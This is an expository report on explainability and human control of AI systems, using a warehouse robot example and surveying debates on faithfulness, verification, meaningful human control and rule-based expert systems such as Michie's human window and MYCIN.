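# Explainability and human control of AI: how programmers understand, correct and verify AI systems before deployment

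## What control, explanation, verification and validation mean

Explainability is the property of an AI system that lets a person obtain true and usable reasons for what it does. Engineers first saw a need for it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they were building expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to specialist problems in medicine, engineering and geology. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) recount in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that the builders wanted explanations partly to test their systems and partly to win users' trust. Interest in explainability returned in the 2010s with neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules.

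Much of the interest in this subject rests on the claim that people can control an AI system only if they can understand why it behaves as it does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes this claim in almost the same terms while discussing "meaningful human control", a philosophical theory of responsibility for machines. Human control, in the plain sense, is people's ability to foresee, direct, correct and stop what a system does, while they build it and while it runs.

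### Two controllers for one robot

Suppose a warehouse uses a wheeled robot to carry goods among its workers. Sensors report the distance, direction and walking speed of the ten nearest people, and a scale reports the weight of the load, which makes 31 numbers. A speed controller turns these numbers into a speed. The programmers have two candidates, and one of them is a rule of three lines:

1. If the nearest person is closer than 2 metres, stop.
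2. Otherwise, if the load is heavier than 100 kilograms, drive at 1 metre per second.
3. Otherwise, drive at 2 metres per second.

The other candidate is a small neural network, a chain of simple calculations with 6,144 numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training. Engineers recorded 1,000 situations in the warehouse and marked the safe speeds for each. Both controllers choose a safe speed in 990 of them.

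The score gives no reason to prefer the rule or the network, but they differ greatly for a programmer, for example in how easily the programmer can predict what the robot will do. Anyone who has read the rule knows what the robot will do in situations that nobody recorded. The programmer can find out what the network will do in any one situation by running it, but has no general statement to predict from and cannot run it on every situation. With only ten settings for each of the 31 inputs, there are 10<sup>31</sup> combinations.

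The rule and the network also differ in how programmers correct them. All ten of the rule's failures involve people walking fast toward the robot from just over 2 metres away. A programmer can add a line for fast walkers and know that the robot's speed will change only in those situations. To correct the network, the programmer collects examples of fast walkers and trains it further. This changes weights throughout the network, so the robot's speed may also change in situations without fast walkers, and the engineers have to repeat all their tests.

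Suppose the controller must order a stop whenever the sensors report a person closer than 2 metres. The rule's first line proves that the rule does this. For the network, the engineers have perhaps 140 recorded situations with a person that close, and the network correctly ordered a stop in all of them. This is good evidence, but it does not prove that the network would do so in other cases. A proof would have to cover the arithmetic of all the weights for every possible input. Specialised software can do this for some networks of this size, but a person cannot do it by reading the weights.

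Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change in an input will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. This is a weaker requirement than being able to work out the whole output in one's head. The definition also includes control, since a model that people could predict but not adjust would meet only part of it.

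The example favours the rule because choosing a speed is an easy task. Nobody has a three-line rule for recognising a person in a camera image.

### Control before release and control in operation

People exercise design-time control before a system goes into use, by choosing between candidates, correcting the one they have chosen, or refusing to release it. They exercise run-time control while the system works, by intervening in what it does or stopping it. In the warehouse, the programmers have design-time control, and a floor supervisor with a stop button has run-time control.

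Most writing on "human oversight" concerns run-time control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges design reviews and audits as forms of oversight but focuses its argument on the period in which a system acts in the world. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), has a wider scope. It distinguishes real-time oversight, which includes the power to halt, modify or override single outputs before harm occurs, from systemic oversight, which includes the power to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Systemic oversight in this sense begins with a system already in use, as when a designer notices that performance is drifting, but the remedy sends the system back to its programmers, so in practice a system moves between design time and run time many times.

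The conditions for the two are similar. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power over it or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job. In their example, a worker beside a factory robot might need a stop button to have causal power. They do not count engineering decisions as oversight, but their conditions also describe the programmers' situation well. The network's programmers have ample causal power, since they can alter each of its 6,144 weights, but they do not know which weights to alter, or in which direction. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose, and much of the disagreement about explanation concerns how much is enough.

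### Explanations for programmers

An explanation that satisfies one person may be useless to another, so *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines explanation relative to a group. Something explains an aspect of a system to a group if and only if working through it makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect. In the paper's example, a car's navigation system directs the driver off the freeway and straight back on because of a radio message about an accident. The message log explains the detour to an engineer, while a typical driver needs a symbol on the map. Feeling that one has understood does not count as understanding. A successful repair does not prove understanding either, because an engineer can install a finished fix for a bug without knowing what was wrong.

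ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, likewise defines explainability by reference to "a given human audience". Preece and colleagues, in earlier work, had counted six kinds of recipient. For most purposes three will do:

- Programmers want to know what in the system produced a behaviour, so that they can change it or decide whether to release it.
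- Operators, such as the floor supervisor, want to know whether to rely on the system at this moment or step in.
- Affected people, such as the workers who walk past the robot, want to know whether it treats them safely and fairly, and sometimes have a legal right to an answer.

In this report, programmer-side explanation means any explanation made for the people who build, debug or approve a system. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, studied how organisations used explanation methods and found that most deployments served machine learning engineers debugging their own models, not the people the models affected. *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) reports a shift toward using explanations both for debugging and to strengthen end users' trust. These two purposes can diverge, since an explanation may win trust without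 being true.

### Readable systems, later explanations and faithfulness

The programmer can understand the three-line rule by reading it, because the text they read determines the robot's speed. For the network, someone has to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation, for example by building a simpler model that approximates the network or by marking the inputs that seem to have mattered most. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a system from its internal workings, and also the name of the research that pursues this. According to a March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually represent its decision process in a form people can understand, even if every parameter can be inspected.

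Weld and Bansal describe a trade-off between using a readable model and explaining a complex one afterwards. A readable model shows exactly what it computes but may perform worse than a complex one. Explaining the model afterwards lets developers use whichever model performs best, but the explanation necessarily differs from what that model does. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the behaviour.

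Suppose the robot slows down in an aisle because its network reacted to the direction in which a worker was walking, but an explanation program reports that the load was heavy. A heavy load would be a good reason to slow down, but the report is false, and a programmer who retrains the network with more examples of heavy loads will be repairing the wrong thing. The ISO/IEC draft defines a rationale as the information on which the system based its decision, and a justification as information that would suffice for the decision, whether or not the system used it. The draft counts an understandable expression of either as an explanation. That may be acceptable for some audiences, but a programmer looking for a fault needs the rationale.

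People cannot detect the difference by asking whether an explanation sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its readers. They imagine a language system whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, because they would trust the answers whose highlights look sensible. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. If an explanation names the load, a better check is for the programmer to change the load, hold the other 30 inputs fixed and see whether the speed changes. Researchers test explanations of text systems similarly, by erasing the words that an explanation marks as important.

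Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against accepting the description "inherently interpretable" without testing it. This applies even to the three-line rule, whose first line mentions the nearest person. If a second neural network finds people in the camera image, a programmer can read only the steps that follow detection, and the reason the robot failed to stop may lie in the network. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the system must leave something out.

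### Policies, trees and the inside of a network

A system's policy is the part that maps each situation to an action. Both speed controllers are policies, but the robot's sensors and brakes are not. A program representation is the form in which a system's behaviour is written, such as rules, source code, network weights or a decision tree. A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. The three-line rule amounts to a small decision tree with two questions and three possible actions.

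A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome on. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers that neurons pass on, vary with the input. According to *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by the AI company Anthropic, researchers know the arithmetic exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see, which makes failures hard to diagnose and fix and safety hard to certify. A system is opaque when people can record its operations but cannot understand them as reasons for its output.

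Researchers who try to read a network look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to a concept a person can name. Many single neurons, the obvious place to look, seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image network that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's activations with only a few features at a time, while keeping enough information to rebuild them. People then examine which inputs switch each feature on, and name it. Because the second network only approximates the first, explanations based on its features may also be unfaithful to the first network.

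Recent work has weakened the case for using sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Testing that reads or alters a model's internal activity, rather than only its inputs and outputs, is called white-box analysis, whether it uses neurons or autoencoder features.

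### Verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that the system and its specification meet people's actual needs. Preece and colleagues repeat a software engineering saying that verification is about building the system right and validation is about building the right system. Some workplaces use the two words interchangeably, which is unfortunate because a system can pass one check and fail the other.

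The three-line rule passes verification because its specification requires an order to stop whenever the sensors report a person closer than 2 metres, and its first line guarantees that order. On dry concrete, the brakes slow the robot by 1.6 metres per second every second, so it stops from 2 metres per second in 1.25 metres. Near the loading dock, where rain blows in, the brakes slow the robot half as quickly and it needs 2.5 metres. If a worker steps out 2 metres ahead of it there, the controller orders the stop at once, as specified, but the robot is still moving at about 0.9 metres per second when it hits the worker. The engineers recorded all 1,000 of their situations on dry days, so they could not have detected this problem from the test score either.

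The mistake is in the number 2, which somebody chose assuming a dry floor. Weld and Bansal make the general point that nobody can trust a proof whose premises may be wrong. Their example is planning programs, which can be proven to find the best plan even though the action descriptions they rely on are usually approximations.

Preece and colleagues suggest that developers care mainly about verification and users about validation. They add that explanations drawn from a system's inner workings serve verification, while post-hoc explanations often serve validation, though they admit they may be overgeneralising. The wet floor example does not fit that division. A programmer who reads the first line can ask where the 2 metres came from, and can change the figure to 3 once somebody has measured the braking distance in the rain. The network may well have the same fault, since its examples came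 from the same dry floor, but it has no line stating a distance that a programmer could question. Even with the rule, a reviewer who has never seen the loading dock in bad weather could read all three lines carefully and approve them, because they don't show that braking takes longer on a wet floor.

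## The argument that control requires explanation, and the objection from reliability

Some writers, Liu and Xu among them, treat the claim that control requires explanation as close to self-evident. Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, calls explainable AI "a necessary input to meaningful human control". Others reply that a system with a good enough record needs no explanation. The disagreement is easier to follow with the argument set out in premises:

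1. To control a system is to be able to foresee what it will do, detect when it goes wrong, and correct it.
2. People can test a system in only finitely many situations.
3. In situations outside the tests, only knowledge of the reasons for a system's behaviour allows people to predict and correct it.
4. Therefore, people can control a system only if they can obtain an explanation of its behaviour.

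The computer scientist Donald Michie defended a version of this argument in the era of rule-based systems. The argument is valid if "control" in premise 1 covers situations outside the tests, as it must for a robot that works among people. Critics who reject the conclusion must then reject a premise, and most reject premise 3.

### How much control is enough

Premise 1 requires the ability to predict what a system will do in a given situation. It does not require foreseeing everything the system will do, which is impossible. A reader of the three-line rule can predict whether the robot will stop in a given situation without knowing how often it will stop tomorrow. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, discusses an example from a United Nations report in which a drone maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know in advance what the drone will do, because they do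 not know what is in the tunnels. Wood points out that this is equally true of soldiers on the same mission, and of a program whose inputs fully determine its outputs.

The crudest way to correct the warehouse robot is to press a stop button, which a floor supervisor can do without knowing why the robot was about to hit somebody. If that counts as control, the conclusion is false. Writers on "meaningful human control" think such control is often not enough. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people, not computers, remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that merely involving a person guarantees little when a system acts at a speed and scale far beyond human capabilities.

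Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the demand into a theory with two necessary conditions. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend, so that its behaviour would change to match if the reasons or facts were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that had learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new photographs correctly, but only by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

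The tracing condition requires that responsibility for the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) write in *Meaningful human control* that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. The person may be one of the system's designers, so a programmer could satisfy the condition.

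Tracking does not obviously require an explanation. A system could respond to all the right reasons even if nobody knew how, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly allow for machine learning that responds to the world reliably enough for its purpose. But they also want people to be able to demonstrate and verify this responsiveness, which requires finding out what the system would do in other circumstances, for instance by giving it photographs of huskies in the snow. Tracing does require understanding, though the theory does not specify how deep that understanding must be.

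Brand gives another argument that control requires explanation. He claims that explanations let people justify a course of action, which lets them take responsibility for it, and that this responsibility brings meaningful control. The argument is mainly about who is answerable for a decision. Programmers could answer for releasing a network by pointing to thorough tests, without explaining any single output.

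Meaningful human control also differs from control in the engineering sense, which *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes as a causal relation between a controller and a machine. Meaningful human control depends more on how well the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons. A network could follow its programmers' reasons well now even if they had no idea how to change it if those reasons changed.

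### What tests can show about untested situations

Premise 2 is true, but engineers can learn more from a finite number of tests than the argument implies. The warehouse network output a stop command in all 140 recorded situations with a person closer than 2 metres. If those situations are a random sample of the ones the robot will meet, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the network fails in at most about 2.1% of such situations. A network that failed in a fraction p of them would have a (1 − p)<sup>140</sup> chance of 140 successes in a row, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.021. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate at this confidence level, so the engineers would need about three million such tests to bring the limit down to one in a million.

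This is a prediction about untested situations that uses no knowledge of the network's reasons, so Premise 3 is false as it stands. Mathematical proof is another exception, since a proof can cover every possible input without giving a reason a person could follow.

The statistical prediction, however, gives only a rate, so the engineers still don't know which situations will go wrong. It also depends on a random sample, but the warehouse engineers recorded only dry days. Wood notes more generally that training cannot include every scenario from every angle and in every type of weather. A more defensible version of premise 3 is that people need to know the reasons for a system's behaviour in order to predict and correct it in *kinds* of situation that the tests did not sample.

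### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anybody knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London cites such gaps in medical knowledge to argue that explanations should not take priority over accuracy in medical AI. As Buijsman (2026) summarises the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work, and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so it would be wrong to hold AI to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests.

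Wrong explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some critics have called the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. These critics assume that explainable systems are less accurate, but according to Buijsman, studies that looked for such a trade-off have not found a clear one.

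Drugs whose mechanism is unknown are a good test of premise 3 because people control them quite well. Doctors choose the dose, watch for side effects and stop the treatment if it goes badly. They learn from randomized trials how often the drug helps and how often it harms. The mechanism becomes important when somebody wants to change what the drug does. Aspirin can make the stomach bleed, and for decades doctors could do little about this except lower the dose or stop the drug. Once researchers found that aspirin blocks enzymes involved both in pain and in protecting the stomach, they could look for painkillers that spare the stomach. Merck sold one, rofecoxib, and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers knew from the mechanism where to intervene, but they still needed trials to discover what else the intervention did.

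Durán and Jongsma have developed the appeal to reliability into a general theory, computational reliabilism. According to Buijsman, the theory holds that people are justified in believing an AI system's results if they come from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends without knowing how the system arrived at it. Besides good test scores, reliability depends on formal methods, the competence of experts and the research culture in which people built and maintain the system. In Buijsman's example, a system that rates people's criminality from images of their faces might do well on a test but would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a sign of criminality.

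This stricter idea of reliability requires some knowledge of what the system responds to. The check is easy with faces, because the designers chose an input that experts already reject. A photograph of a wolf contains an animal and a background, and somebody has to find out which one the program uses before experts can object. This form of reliabilism therefore requires something close to an explanation whenever the input mixes good evidence with bad.

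Krishnan, another critic whom Buijsman discusses, considers the objection that people need explanations to discover discrimination. She answers that they can compare outcomes. If a bank's network rejects women more often than men with similar finances, a table of its decisions will show this, and there are ways to reduce the bias without explaining the network. This is a sound point about detecting faults, provided somebody thinks to compare the right groups. A comparison may also reveal faults that an explanation would not. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) describes a program that recognises cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. The program does not use skin colour as a reason for its answers, so a list of its reasons would not reveal the problem.

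### Animals that people control without reading their minds

Wood suggests that soldiers should treat opaque AI much as they treat animals. The handler of an assault dog has trained with it, can usually predict what it will do, and knows when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist may have a better theory of dogs but will probably be worse at predicting this one. Wood expects explanations to add little in combat. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody will read its explanations during the mission. If somebody does supervise it, a short explanation may leave out the important factor, and the supervisor may not have time to read a full one. Explanations might also give armies the impression that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides them.

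People can control a horse without seeing its inner workings. A rider can direct it, slow it down and usually stop it while knowing nothing about its nervous system. But riders also use the reasons for a horse's behaviour. A rider who knows that a horse shies at flapping plastic can expect trouble at a building site new to them both. Wood similarly recognises six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, and identifies most of them by their reasons, such as a female dog having passed recently or food being nearby. Wood learned these explanations by living with the dog, not by examining its brain. A programmer can sometimes learn the reasons for a network's behaviour from outside too, by changing its inputs and watching what it does.

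Knowing why a horse behaves as it does matters more when the horse develops a fault. If it starts to buck, a trainer can drill it until it stops. But if it bucks because the saddle hurts its back, the saddle will still hurt after the drill, and the horse may buck again with the next rider. A trainer who finds the cause can change the saddle.

The comparison with animals also makes neural networks seem more reliable than they are. People have thousands of years of experience with horses, and much of what a rider learns from one horse applies to the next. Networks can fail in ways that nobody would expect from a person or an animal. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. A company can also install one network in thousands of vehicles, which then all have the same fault.

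### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins agrees that the purpose of requiring explanations is control. An explanation is supposed to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a system's decision. Robbins argues that an explanation can do this only where machine learning is unnecessary.

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the explanation is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood. A bank employee can see that these reasons are unacceptable, and that little debt and a high income relative to rent would be relevant reasons for approving another application. In both cases the employee must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, Robbins argues, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. If the employee does not know which considerations are acceptable,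 the explanation does not help the employee judge the decision.

Robbins concludes that people should decide which decisions require an explanation and not use machine learning for those, and that accuracy is enough for the rest. For example, software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest detects it with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins does not consider the lack of an explanation a reason to reject the software.

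People who can judge a consideration often can't write the program, though the dilemma assumes they can. Anyone can see that snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf, but nobody has written rules that reliably recognise a wolf in a photograph. Rejecting a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones and weighting each correctly. Even the bank employee, who can name several good reasons for a loan, may not know how to weigh rent against savings. An explanation can therefore be useful to someone who could not have written the program.

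Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, argues that people use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot put into words, so they cannot tell whether an explanation in words is accurate. A network that never receives an applicant's race may use some combination of other facts as a substitute for it, and an explanation in familiar terms may not reveal this. Robbins adds that people who can check an output do not need an explanation of it. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether the classification is right.

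The difficulty with translation is serious, but programmers can partly address it by changing the input named in an explanation, as with the robot's load. Putting snow behind a husky can expose a false explanation, though it will not reveal every pattern in the network.

The biopsy is enough for a doctor who has to settle one case, but a programmer with a hundred misclassified moles also wants to know what they have in common and which moles the program will get wrong next. Robbins's argument is about users who have to evaluate single outputs, and it doesn't cover models that people can read from the start. Robbins also grants that knowing how a model generally works may interest people who are choosing between models, which programmers also do before release.

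### Accurate advice and poor decisions

Buijsman agrees with the critics that outcomes are what matter, and argues that this standard often favours explanation. In high-stakes work an AI system usually advises a person, who then decides. The accuracy of the decisions can therefore differ from the accuracy of the system, because people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI system with 86% accuracy, and could then change their answer. Although they earned extra money for correct answers, their accuracy was 55.5% without the advice and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

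Buijsman concludes that the advice made no difference because people did not follow it, but this cannot be the whole explanation. If they had switched in 28% of disagreements, regardless of who was right, their accuracy should have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. Either they switched disproportionately often when the system was wrong, or the system was less accurate on the experiment's reviews than it was overall. The result still shows that accurate systems do not automatically improve decisions, but it is weaker evidence that people stubbornly ignore good advice.

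Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with help from AI systems of differing accuracy. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. Experience improved performance with the weaker system but reduced it with the better one, apparently because experienced recruiters were more inclined to trust their own judgment.

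These experiments show that a reliable component can make a whole process less reliable, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common kinds of explanation, such as scores for how much each input mattered, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. In the same studies, people who received explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do. Buijsman infers that the explanations did not help people understand the system, so the studies show little about what real understanding would achieve. This inference is reasonable, but it leaves only a few studies in favour of explanation. In some, people over-relied on the AI less often when they received explanations designed to make its answers easier to check. In another, by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations.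 People who received only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept doing so after its accuracy fell.

Buijsman advises changing an AI's role when nobody can explain its outputs. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. Doctors can then use the test results to explain their diagnosis. At a health insurer, an AI system approves the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who evaluate them without its help. In both cases, people keep control by arranging the work so that the decisions that most need reasons do not depend on an opaque output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against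 all medical AI that lacks explainability.

None of this bears directly on programmers, because the recruiters were using a system, while programmers decide what the system will be. Researchers have studied developers in separate experiments. Buijsman's argument about repeated mistakes is more relevant. The quality of a system's decisions years after its release depends on how well people can find and repair its faults, as well as on its initial accuracy. Explanations could allow more targeted repairs, though Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, because developers have few ways to change a network other than training it on more or different data. They can now alter some internal parts that drive a behaviour, but these parts interact with others, so the results are not always as intended.

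### Justification in place of explanation

In April 2026, philosophers proposed another solution, which is to ask that AI systems be justifiable instead of explainable. Their distinction is much like the one the ISO/IEC draft makes between a rationale and a justification. An explanation must give the "motivating" reasons that led to an action, and methods that approximate a black box after the fact cannot provide them. A justification needs only "normative" reasons in favour of the action, which people can supply. On this view, people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

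This might satisfy a loan applicant who wants to know whether the rejection was correct, but it is much less useful for prediction. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who makes the best possible move because it makes the board look balanced. The move is justified, since there are excellent reasons for it, but nobody who knew the player's actual reason would take this player's advice on the next move. A programmer deciding whether to release a network has a similar problem, because the outputs that matter are mostly ones the network has not yet produced. Normative reasons would support prediction if they showed that the *method* of choosing moves was sound, but somebody would need to know the method or test it extensively to show that.

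### What programmers need explanations for

Programmers can have some control over a network without being able to explain it. The warehouse programmers could put the first line of the three-line rule in front of the network, so that the robot receives an order to stop when the sensors report a person closer than 2 metres, whatever speed the network chooses. They could also limit the robot to aisles that are closed to people, or decline to release it. None of these measures requires them to know why the network chooses its speeds. However, the added line protects only against a danger that somebody foresaw, and it does not change the network.

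The argument that control requires explanation is much stronger when programmers need to correct a fault at its source. Suppose the network drives too fast in twelve recorded situations, all with a heavy load and a worker on the robot's left. The cause is that a barrier ran along the left side of the route where the programmers recorded the training data. People on that side were never in the robot's way, so the network learned to give them too little weight. The programmers, however, guess that the load is to blame, add examples with heavy loads, and retrain the network until it handles all twelve situations correctly. The network may still give too little weight to people on the left when the load is light, which the programmers had no reason to examine. If they had known the cause, they would have recorded new data on a route without a barrier and tested every kind of situation with people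 on the left.

The programmers might have removed the fault by luck, without an explanation, for instance by training on a large new collection of data from other routes. They need an explanation if they want to aim at the cause and know which situations the correction should affect. This is nearly true by definition, since nobody can aim at a cause without some idea of what it is. The explanation has to be faithful, but it does not have to come from inside the network. The programmers could discover the problem by moving a simulated worker from the right to the left and comparing the speeds.

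Even the critics accept much of this argument. Wood thinks explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design systems and investigate their faults, because it makes that work quicker and more effective. Robbins grants that an explanation of why a self-driving car hit a barrier would help prevent another crash. They object to requiring explanations for users in combat, or for every decision an AI system makes.

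Whether an explanation is helpful depends on its quality and the effort needed to produce it. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which coloured maps marked the parts of a dog photograph that supported two different labels. The map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a programmer could learn little from either about why the system preferred one label. Programmers have time to test a doubtful explanation, unlike a soldier under fire. They may also not need one. If a chess program plays badly and a wrong move harms nobody, training it again and counting its wins may take less work than explaining its moves.

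## Programs written in terms people can follow: rule-based systems

The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s wrote a program's knowledge as rules, in the vocabulary of specialists, so that the specialists could find faults and correct them at their source. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) made the case for this approach to general readers. They argued that computers would become too complex and opaque for anyone to control unless programmers designed them to suit human minds.

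### Look-up tables, deep searches and the human window

The main example is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented at a conference in 1977. It played the ending in which one side has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. Thompson had worked backwards through all of the roughly four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and chess masters expect to do so. Two masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winnable.

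Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook when defending this ending. The program, playing from the table, separated them repeatedly because this postponed defeat for longest. The masters wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but the only explanation they could get from the program or Thompson was that the moves were in the table.

A program can also choose its moves by searching, which means trying out possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. Such a program stores little and calculates a great deal. It can justify a move by printing every position it examined, but there may be a million of them, or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston compare this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when between 100 and 200 alarms went off in the first few minutes and the operators could not work out what was wrong.

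A look-up table therefore gives too little reason for its answers, and a deep search gives too much. Michie and Johnston call the narrow band between them the human window. A program fits the window if the amount it stores and the amount it calculates are both on a human scale. They offer rough figures for that scale, using the bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question:

| Human capacity | Estimate |
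|---|---|
| Information taken in through one channel | 30 bits per second |
| Information a person can store by the age of 50 | 10<sup>10</sup> bits |
| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 per second |
| Items held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach an item in long-term memory | 2 seconds |

A deep search covers too many positions for anyone to follow. A person who needed to make only one distinction per position would take 15 hours to go through a million positions and about two months to go through a hundred million. Chess masters consider perhaps thirty positions before they move.

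The figures explain the problem with Thompson's table less well. Recording where four pieces stand and which move to play takes about 30 bits, so the whole table comes to about 1.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> bits, roughly 1% of what a person can supposedly store. Someone reading 30 bits per second without sleep could finish it in 46 days. This person would then defend the ending perfectly without knowing why the king should leave the rook. The table lacks concepts such as goals, risks and tactical ideas, and Michie and Johnston themselves put more weight on this than on its size.

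Michie and Johnston feared that engineers would use similar tables to run factories, air traffic or weapons, with situations in place of chess positions and actions in place of moves. If such a system did something as strange as separating the king and rook, its supervisors could not tell whether it had found an unusual solution or broken down. In the most serious case, an air-defence computer reports that twenty Russian missiles are on their way. Michie and Johnston insisted that the officer in charge must be able to ask what the report is based on before responding.

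The danger was real, since American forces had received three false warnings of a Soviet attack within eight months in 1979 and 1980. One occurred because somebody had fed an exercise tape into the system. An explanation that traced the warning to the tape would have given an officer good reason to reject it.

Thompson's chess table is easier to check than a table for air defence would be. The rules of chess are complete, so if the program that built the table has no bugs, every move in it is correct. A programmer can check that program instead of four million moves. Nobody has complete rules for recognising a missile attack, so an air-defence table would contain mistakes, and people would need some way to tell them from correct answers that merely look odd.

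### Structure, interface and performance

Michie and Johnston think that whether anyone can explain a computation depends on the program's structure, so an interface added to an opaque program cannot explain it. They compare such an interface to a powerful telescope for people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curve of the earth. In their view, the program itself must represent its knowledge in concepts that people already have. They considered rule-based expert systems a start, but thought much research was still needed.

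They also accept that such programs may perform worse, and say that performance must be sacrificed for transparency because machines keep getting cheaper while people do not. This is a good argument when the program is slower or needs more memory, since better hardware can make up for that. It is weaker when the understandable program gives worse answers. A player who always keeps the king and rook together will sometimes lose sooner than a player using the table, and a faster computer would not prevent this.

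Michie and Johnston accept a black box for some tasks, such as scheduling jobs, if the program does them better than a human manager. They want an "open box" for problems so difficult that people and machines must solve them together, and for those that involve life and death or the running of the economy.

### How MYCIN answered questions

MYCIN, which Michie and Johnston cite as a true expert system, advised doctors on diagnosing infections and choosing antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others developed it at Stanford University in the 1970s. One of its rules is that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test for bacteria) and round (a coccus), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty of 0.8, where 1 is definite.

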